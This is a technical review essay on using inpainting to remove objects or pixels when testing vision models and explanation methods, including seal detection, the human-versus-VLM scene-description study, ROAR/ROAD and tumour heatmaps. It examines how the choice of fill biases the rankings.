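Aghakishiyeva and colleagues removed harbour seals from 44 photographs and tested a detector trained to find them, a YOLOv9 model fine-tuned on 1,897 drone images. The detector found nothing in 36 of the edited photographs. If the removal were perfect, any good detector would find nothing, whether it recognises seals by shape, colour or texture. The 8 photographs in which this one still found something are more interesting, but they could mean either that the detector responds to ice or that the inpainter drew something like a seal.

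They chose Stable Diffusion over three other inpainters by looking at the results. Removing one seal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in its neighbour. The loss of that seal may have caused the rise, or the newly drawn ice may have. Refilling a patch of plain ice elsewhere in the same photographs would have helped to distinguish the two, but they did not run this control.

The test with new backgrounds also shows how an average can mislead. The overall miss rate was 6.4%, but it was 31.8% on beaches, 18.2% among rocks and 15.9% in winter landscapes. These three backgrounds account for 29 of the 42 misses. The classifier hardly ever missed a seal in offices, cities and deserts. The combined miss rate for beaches, rocks and winter landscapes was 22%, which is more informative for someone who counts seals in the wild than a rate that includes offices.

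### The fishing rod and the white bird

*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, by Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, measures how much a description of a scene changes when an object is removed. It uses this method, called Counterfactual Semantic Saliency, to compare models with people who saw the same edited pictures.

The study used 307 photographs of complex scenes. GPT-4o listed the objects in each, the segmentation model SAM3 outlined them, and Google's Nano Banana 2 removed them one at a time, producing 1,306 edited versions, three to six per scene. The study then asked 227 people and 19 vision-language models to guess in one sentence what might be happening, leaving out objects that don't help to explain the scene. The people wrote 16,603 usable descriptions, about ten per image. No one saw two versions of the same scene, because remembering the missing object could have influenced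 the second description.

A separate model turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The importance of an object o is

importance(o) = 1 − average of cos(d, d')

where d is the embedding of a description of the original, d' is the embedding of a description of the version without o, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. The average runs over all pairs, which for a model means 5 × 5 = 25. Even if removing an object changed nothing, its importance would be above zero, because two descriptions of the same picture rarely match exactly. For this reason, the ranking of objects within a scene means more than the numbers themselves.

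To measure how well people agree, Wen and colleagues split the descriptions of each edited image into two groups of about five. The two groups picked the same most important object in 73% of scenes. The models matched the first group's pick in 57% to 65% of scenes, compared with about 25% for picking an object at random. The study also compared the full rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.58 between the two groups and between 0.37 and 0.51 for the models.

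In one scene, people's descriptions changed most when the fishing rod was removed, because what had looked like fishing equipment now looked like rubbish. None of the 19 models ranked the rod first. Removing a white bird, which covers a larger area, changed their descriptions more. Across all the scenes, object size, a central position and strong visual contrast generally had more influence on the models' descriptions than on people's, while the presence of a person had less. Models that were more sensitive to size than people tended to match people less often (r = −0.61 across the 19 models).

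If the fills were worse for large objects, that could have produced the result about size. People saw the same images, so bad fills could have affected their descriptions too, but this protects the comparison only if people and models react to bad fills in the same way. A person might ignore a smeared patch of wall that a model describes. The shared images may also raise the 73%, because two groups of people who see the same strange fill will probably both mention it.

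The models match people less often in some kinds of scene, but not all. Wen and colleagues sorted the scenes into quarters by how consistently individual people's descriptions pointed to the same object.

| Scenes | Average match for models | Match between people |
|---|---|---|
| Least agreement | 33.8% | 28.6% |
| Second quarter | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| Third quarter | 73.5% | 98.7% |
| Most agreement | 91.8% | 100% |

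The models did no worse than people where people agreed least. People's near-perfect figures in the bottom two rows are partly a result of the sorting, which used the same descriptions as the comparison, so the gap in those rows may be smaller than it looks.

### Checks on the edited scenes

Wen and colleagues discarded every mask that covered more than 30% of the image, and excluded backgrounds such as sky and sea. Shetty and colleagues used the same limit because their inpainter worked poorly on large objects. The limit removes the cases where the inpainter would have to generate most of the picture. The remaining fills still vary in quality, since a mask covering 25% of the image is much harder to fill than one covering 2%. Because of the limit, neither study's results cover very large objects.

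Fourteen people checked the removals, two for each image. They saw the original, with the object marked in red, beside the edited version and answered whether the object was gone. If either said no, the researchers looked at the image and discarded it if the removal had failed. This catches objects that survive or come back, but not a lamp that Nano Banana 2 added where the object had been, because the object is gone and the correct answer is yes. Wen and colleagues write that neither the participants nor the models detected artefacts, but the participants were not asked about artefacts.

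Nano Banana 2 can also change pixels outside the mask. In one scene, it removed a television and the pink light its LEDs cast on the wall. This is correct if the edit is meant to show the room as it would look without the television. But the measured importance then combines the effects of the television and its glow, and the glow may matter more than the television to a description of the room's mood.

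To test whether such changes explain the size result, Wen and colleagues used PSNR, which is higher when pixels match better, to compare each edited image with its original outside a slightly widened mask. PSNR's correlation with mask size was −0.166, so images with larger masks tended to change slightly more outside them, but mask size explains only about 3% of the variation in PSNR. They then correlated PSNR with importance. Only one model, gpt-5.4-nano, differed significantly from people, and its correlation was weaker than theirs even though it was more sensitive to object size. Changes outside the mask are therefore unlikely to explain why the models were more sensitive to size than people were.

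However, PSNR doesn't distinguish correct changes from mistakes. The loss of the pink light is correct, but it lowers PSNR just as a recoloured wall would. PSNR also doesn't account for what a change means. A sign that disappears from a shop window affects few pixels but could change the description completely.

As a last check, Wen and colleagues remade all 1,306 images with MAT, a GAN inpainter that works very differently from Nano Banana 2, and ran all 19 models again. The models still matched people less often than people matched each other, and the differences in sensitivity to size, position, contrast and people remained. The gap therefore doesn't depend on a quirk specific to Nano Banana 2.

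But the study reports no human descriptions of the MAT images. It therefore compared the models' rankings from MAT images with people's rankings from Nano Banana 2 images, whereas the two groups of people it compared with each other had seen identical pictures. Any difference between the two sets of fills would lower the agreement between models and people without changing the agreement between the two groups of people. Some gap would probably have appeared even if the models described scenes exactly as people do, so the gap that remained with MAT images is weaker evidence than it seems.

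The study also doesn't report whether the two inpainters give the same importance to each object. If a model matches people in 60% of scenes with each inpainter, these could be the same scenes, or the two sets could overlap in as few as 20% of all scenes. Wen and colleagues did compare importance scores across different embedding models and found correlations of about 0.95. The same calculation for the two inpainters would show whether a finding such as "the rod matters more than the bird" depends on the fill.

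### Controls for a removal test

Generating several fills for the same gap shows whether a result depends on one random draw. For an average over many photographs, it is usually better to spend the computing time on more photographs. If true effects vary between photographs with standard deviation σ_p, and fills of the same gap vary with standard deviation σ_f, then k fills for each of n photographs give an average with variance

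σ_p²/n + σ_f²/(nk)

If the measured effect of removing an object has a standard deviation of 0.3 between photographs and 0.3 between fills of the same photograph, ten fills for each of 100 photographs give an average effect with a standard error of about 0.031, while one fill for each of 1,000 photographs gives 0.013. But in a single scene, one unlucky fill can determine which object is called the "most important", because that label goes to the object with the highest measured value.

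*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tests ten networks that search for similar images, using images with everything except the object blanked out. This moved one network's representation of the object closer to those of objects photographed on plain backgrounds, so the blank surroundings themselves acted as context. When the study instead used three fills that preserve some statistics of the original image, all ten networks still did much worse than on complete images, so plainness alone is unlikely to have caused the drop.

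Using several inpainters that differ in design and training data rules out the quirks of any one of them as the explanation for a result, but not a tendency they share, such as drawing empty road wherever a car stood. To compare models with people, researchers need to show both groups every set of images.

Inpainting an equal area of plain background shows how much the editing itself changes the output. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested this on two vision-language models that answered whether an object was present, refilling two object-sized patches of background in each of 99 COCO photographs. The refills changed the log-odds of "yes" by 0.32 to 0.41, whereas removing the object changed them by 2.8 to 3.8. For scale, an increase of 0.4 raises a probability of 50% to about 60%, and an increase of 2.8 raises it to about 94%. Ordinary traces of editing therefore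 explain little of the effect of removal. The control can still understate the effect of editing, because a patch of lawn is easier to fill than the space behind a person, and removing a person may leave their shadow in the image.

An editor that removes objects by redrawing the whole picture can also be told to change nothing, which shows how often redrawing alone changes the model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports such a test with 500 images and the model Qwen3.5-9B, which judged how a sentence relates to a picture. Its answer changed in 3.6% of cases when the picture was redrawn without removal and in 9.4% when an object was removed. When the model reasoned in words before answering, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%, so more than half of the changes after removal could have occurred without it. This control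 covers damage to the whole picture but not mistakes in filling the gap left by an object, because nothing is removed.

A study that replaces objects can use a similar control. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) erases an object with LaMa and paints in something that fits the scene well or badly. It also makes a version with the same kind of object painted back in. If a model does worse on that version than on the original photograph, the repainting caused at least part of the drop.

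People inspecting the edited images can rule out failed removals and, if asked suitable questions, leftover shadows and unwanted additions. They cannot tell whether the fill shows what was behind the object. An automatic check takes less human effort but is harder to interpret. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of Mohammad and Younis's 100 edited images. Excluding those 20 lowered the average measure of reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228 but hardly changed the ranking of the 30 models.

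Mohammad and Younis attribute these detections of removed objects to traces, such as shadows. But a detector can also rely on context, and may report a keyboard because there is a monitor above the empty desk. Someone could check the 20 images for any remaining shadow or outline. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses inpainting to exclude cases in which a model reports a removed object from context alone. Those cases matter most to a study of context, and excluding them would make the models look less reliant on context than they are.

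## Scoring explanations by removing pixels

Researchers also use removal to judge explanations. In the deletion metric, a map does well if removing its top-ranked pixels quickly lowers the classifier's score. Many maps are themselves made by removing pixels, so the test partly repeats the procedure it should check. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the test under its older name, pixel flipping, and replaces the removed pixels with "a placeholder value". Whoever runs the test chooses that value, and a map may do well only because its maker chose the same one.

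### How the fill can decide the winner

Suppose a classifier recognises a killer whale by its black back and a white patch, which are equal in size. The score is 0.9, and it falls to 0.3 if either region changes colour. One researcher makes a map by painting regions black. Painting the back black changes nothing, so this map ranks the white patch first. Another researcher paints regions white, and the resulting map ranks the back first. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for both maps, where lower is better.

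| Map | Test paints pixels black | Test paints pixels white |
|---|---|---|
| Made with black | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Made with white | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Each map wins the test that shares its fill, although the classifier depends equally on both regions.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that a brute-force search could find the order of removal with the best possible score. That order is also a valid explanation, closely related to explanations made by covering parts of the image. So the map that scores best on any such test is one made by replacing pixels with the test's own fill.

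### Testing FIDO with its own inpainter

Chang and colleagues tested FIDO on 1,533 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet had classified correctly. They removed pixels in the order given by each method's map and filled the gaps with the same GAN that FIDO had used to make its maps. They then counted the pixels they had to remove to lower the log-odds by a given percentage of the drop from replacing the whole image. FIDO with the GAN needed fewer pixels than the competing methods.

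They chose the GAN because setting pixels to zero produces off-distribution images, and they admit that FIDO "may be better adapted" to a test that uses the GAN. They reply that two other versions of FIDO also beat the versions with simple fills. One fills gaps with the average of nearby visible pixels and the other uses a variational autoencoder, so neither uses exactly the same fill as the test. This only partly answers the objection, because both fills depend on the surroundings, as the GAN's do, and may resemble its output more than blur or noise does.

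The comparison with meaningful perturbation has another weakness. Chang and colleagues gave both methods the same penalty per pixel to make the comparison fair, but they write in an appendix that meaningful perturbation needs roughly five times the penalty to produce visually comparable maps.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested inpainting-based maps by turning 1,792 pixels at a time grey. Ordinary LIME and the sliding patch also use grey fill, which should have favoured them in this test, but their inpainting versions scored better. This is stronger evidence for inpainting than FIDO's own test, which filled the removed pixels with the same GAN that FIDO used to make its maps. In the grey test, FIDO barely beat meaningful perturbation. The two papers used different photographs and settings, so the fill may not explain the whole difference between FIDO's results, but an advantage from using the same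 fill in the method and the test would produce this pattern.

A test that uses an unrelated fill can still be flawed. On the Places365 photographs, the sliding patch's maps did worse than random maps, perhaps because scattered grey pixels disturb the classifier more than one compact grey region. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random removal to pixel flipping to demonstrate this flaw, with both a zero fill and a noise fill. It attributes the falling score to the combined effect of losing the information in the removed pixels and making the image unusual by replacing isolated pixels.

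### Retraining after the removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, tries to make the altered images ordinary. Its test is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Make an attribution map for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the most important pixels, for example the top 30%, with a constant colour.
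3. Train a new network on the altered training photographs and measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.
4. Repeat this for other percentages. The more the accuracy falls, the better the map.

The new network is trained on images containing the constant colour, so the colour should no longer disrupt its predictions. But the test requires a lot of training, which Hooker and colleagues repeat five times for each method and percentage. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) trained 120 networks, three for each combination of eight methods and five percentages. It used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, because ImageNet would have required too much retraining.

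Retraining also means that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, its scores reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original network uses. Suppose a network uses only the sky in the collection of photographs where the sky and the sea always have the same colour. One map correctly marks the sky and another wrongly marks the sea. If we remove every sky, the new network learns to use the sea and makes no mistakes, and if we remove every sea, it does just as well using the sky. Both maps get the worst possible score, so ROAR can't tell which is correct.

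Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant inputs are removed. They treat a large drop in accuracy as good evidence for a map. If accuracy stays high, either the removed pixels carried little information or the remaining pixels carry the same information.

A pixel in a photograph usually resembles its neighbours, so if a map marks scattered pixels and they are removed, the ones around each gap largely reveal what was there. This may explain a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Four methods did much better, and two of them, which produce smooth maps, did best by a small margin. When the researchers smoothed the maps of their own method,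 it performed about as well as those two. Smoothing a map adds no information about the network, so a test that rewards it is measuring something besides the quality of the explanation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD, a later test designed to improve on it, are both persistently biased towards blurry maps.

### Class information in the mask

A retrained network can also learn from where the missing pixels are, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. Rong and colleagues, who developed ROAD ("remove and debias"), measured this effect by training a ResNet-18 on only the masks for CIFAR-10 images, with no pixel values from the photographs. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full photographs. When the missing pixels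 were filled with a constant colour, a small second network could find them almost perfectly, so a network trained on the filled photographs has access to nearly everything the mask reveals about the class.

ROAD uses a fill that is harder to detect. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If a neighbour is missing too, its value is another unknown. This gives one linear equation per missing pixel, and a computer can solve them together quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the exact averages.

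They tested how consistently eight attribution methods are ranked when using this fill. With a good method, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important pixels are removed first and stay high when the least important are removed first. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
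|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The mask explains some of the disagreement between the two removal orders under the constant fill. One of the four integrated-gradients variants produced masks that alone gave almost 80% accuracy. It was the worst of the four when the most important pixels were removed first, and the best when the least important were removed first. Its masks probably kept accuracy high in both cases, which counts against a map in the first order and in its favour in the second. With the linear fill, this variant came first in both orders.

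But a network that hasn't been retrained can't have learned what the masks mean, and its rankings disagreed just as much. In that case, the unusual look of the constant fill is a more likely cause.

Rankings with and without retraining agree so well under the linear fill that ROAD skips retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

The results are a good reason to skip the retraining, but they don't show that ROAD's ranking is correct. Two tests that use the same fill can agree because they share its bias, and the preference for blurry maps is one possible bias of this kind. Rong and colleagues add that the two removal orders need not agree perfectly, since a method may be especially good at finding the pixels that don't matter.

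### Removing parts of animals

Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, tested explanations of vision transformers by removing whole parts of an object, such as an animal's head. They used PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with the parts outlined. They compared six inpainters by eye. They wanted the gap filled with background, but LaMa and another model could redraw the missing part, so they chose MI-GAN, a small and fast GAN. Even if its fills look natural, a dog with grass in place of its head is unlike the photographs in ImageNet.

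One of their measures ranks an image's parts in two ways, by the sum of the map's values within each part and by the effect of removing that part alone, and compares the rankings with a rank correlation ρ. They report (1 + ρ)/2, so a map with no relation to the effects scores 50%. For ViT-Base, a standard transformer, seven of the eight maps scored between 69.5% and 71.2%. These differences are small enough that a modest change in the fill could reorder the maps.

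Badisa and Channappayya report that the method Beyond Intuition did better than other methods when they masked pixels but lost this advantage when they inpainted them. Their two main tables give only the inpainting results, so they don't show how much the ranking changed. Beyond Intuition still did best on every measure for one of the four transformers.

Another of their findings is less certain. They write that raw attention maps, a very simple method, beat more complex ones on two measures for a transformer called DINO. One measure is how often the label changes when the most important parts of the image are removed. Three of DINO's eight values on this measure, including the one for raw attention, are identical to those of another transformer, which may be a copying error.

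### Replacing tumours with healthy tissue

In *IBO* (inpainting-based occlusion), Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) tested the same heatmaps with six fills, which shows directly whether the ranking changes with the fill. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise tumours in images of lymph nodes with 98.6% accuracy. For 100 images with tumours, they made heatmaps with seven methods, most of which compute a coarse map from the network's internal features. They divided each heatmap into five levels of importance and filled the image regions in the top four, starting with the most important.

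One of the fills came from a diffusion model trained only on healthy tissue. The table gives the area under the tumour-probability curve for four of the six fills, where lower is better. It also shows how well each heatmap overlaps the tumour's marked outline, where higher is better.

| Method | Overlap with tumour | Diffusion fill | Blur | Average colour | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Grad | 0.690 | 0.534 | 0.477 | 0.372 | 0.486 |
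| Grad-CAM | 0.648 | 0.599 | 0.536 | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.647 | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.479 | 0.559 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.646 | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.422 | 0.629 |
| Score-CAM | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.609 | 0.508 | 0.590 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.565 | 0.454 | 0.606 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.426 | 0.862 | 0.851 | 0.787 | 0.863 |

Full-Grad ranked first and Eigen-CAM last with all six fills, but the order of the methods between them depended on the fill. XGrad-CAM, for instance, ranked second with the average colour and sixth with black.

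Afshar and colleagues treat the ranking of methods by overlap with the tumour as the correct one. By this standard, the diffusion fill put five of the seven methods in the right place, and no other fill put more than three there. But the overlaps of the five methods in the middle differ by less than 0.005, and another 100 images could easily put them in a different order. Overlap also measures whether a map marks the tumour, but the network may have used something else.

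The two remaining fills, ROAD's noisy linear fill and random values drawn from the image's own colours, gave the same order as blur. If agreement between fills were the standard, the diffusion fill would look like the outlier.

The check on realism also has a problem, because it would give a perfect score to a fill that restored the tumour exactly. Afshar and colleagues used LPIPS to compare each filled image with the original and counted a small distance as a good result. After they filled the most important level, the distance was 0.038 for diffusion, 0.070 for blur and 0.111 for black. Agarwal and Nguyen treated a large LPIPS distance as a sign that the object was gone, so a fill that restored the tumour would get their worst possible score.

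### Painting in the runner-up class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf propose a different use of inpainting in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They mask the 10% to 50% of an image that an explanation map marks as most important, then ask Stable Diffusion to paint in the classifier's second-choice class. The map passes the test only if the classifier then chooses that class, rather than another label such as "jigsaw puzzle". To make sure Stable Diffusion could draw the classes, they had it generate 20 pictures of each and kept only those classes that the classifier recognised at least half the time. This left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50.

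The choice of fill changed which explanation method ranked first. On three convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in every test that deleted, blurred or averaged pixels, but Grad-CAM or Full-Grad ranked first in the inpainting test. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well in the older tests because its maps are scattered, and scattered changes push an image off-distribution. In support, they show that the older tests often failed to separate real maps from random ones. On VGG, the average distance between the methods' scores and the random map's score was 0.55 with inpainting, 0.42 with blur and 0.10 with the average colour. On a vision transformer, however, blur gave a slightly larger distance than inpainting (0.59 against 0.57).

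The new test may have the opposite bias. Cohen and colleagues first reduce each map to patches of 16 × 16 pixels so that Stable Diffusion doesn't have to fill in scattered pixels. This discards the fine detail in SmoothGrad's maps but suits Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

The scoring is also somewhat circular. When the label changes as intended, the test uses the method under test to make a second map, this time of the inpainted image. The score is the share of that map's top pixels that lie in the painted area or were already important for the second-choice class. A method that marked the middle of every photograph, whatever the network did, would get a perfect score each time the label changed.

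Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between the maps that the different tests ranked first. The participants overwhelmingly preferred the inpainting test's top-ranked maps. People can judge whether a map fits the picture and the label, but they can't see which pixels the network used, so their preference doesn't show which test is right.

### Rankings that depend on the fill

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) take up the fill's influence in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, where the occlusion strategy is the way of filling the removed pixels. A simple calculation shows how far the two removal orders can help with this separation. For each map, one can compute

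gap = area when the least important pixels go first − area when the most important go first

Suppose the areas are 0.70 and 0.20, a gap of 0.50. If a harsher fill lowers both curves by 0.10 throughout, the areas become 0.60 and 0.10, and the gap is still 0.50. A mask that raises accuracy equally in both orders also leaves the gap unchanged.

Comparing the two orders cannot correct for the choice of fill in the killer whale image, where the fill determines which regions change at all. The map made with black has a gap of 0.30 when the test paints pixels black and −0.30 when it paints them white.

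A ranking made with a single fill shows only which map best identifies the pixels whose replacement with that fill lowers this network's score fastest. In the tumour test, Grad-CAM++ beat XGrad-CAM with black and with the diffusion fill, but lost to it with blur and the average colour, so the test doesn't show which of the two explains the network better. Full-Grad's win over Eigen-CAM is much firmer because it held with all six fills, though only for one network and 100 images.

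Even with the same fill, the ranking of explanation methods can depend on how many pixels are removed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran pixel flipping with a simple inpainting fill. The classifier's score initially fell fastest with integrated gradients but then stalled, which the paper links to adversarial examples. A change in ranking like this is visible in the full curves but not in the area under each curve.

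Trying more fills won't reveal a bias that they all share, such as one toward smooth maps. A simple check for that bias is to blur each map slightly and score it again. If a blurred copy scores much better than the original, the test favors smoothness, and the ranking should compare maps of similar smoothness.
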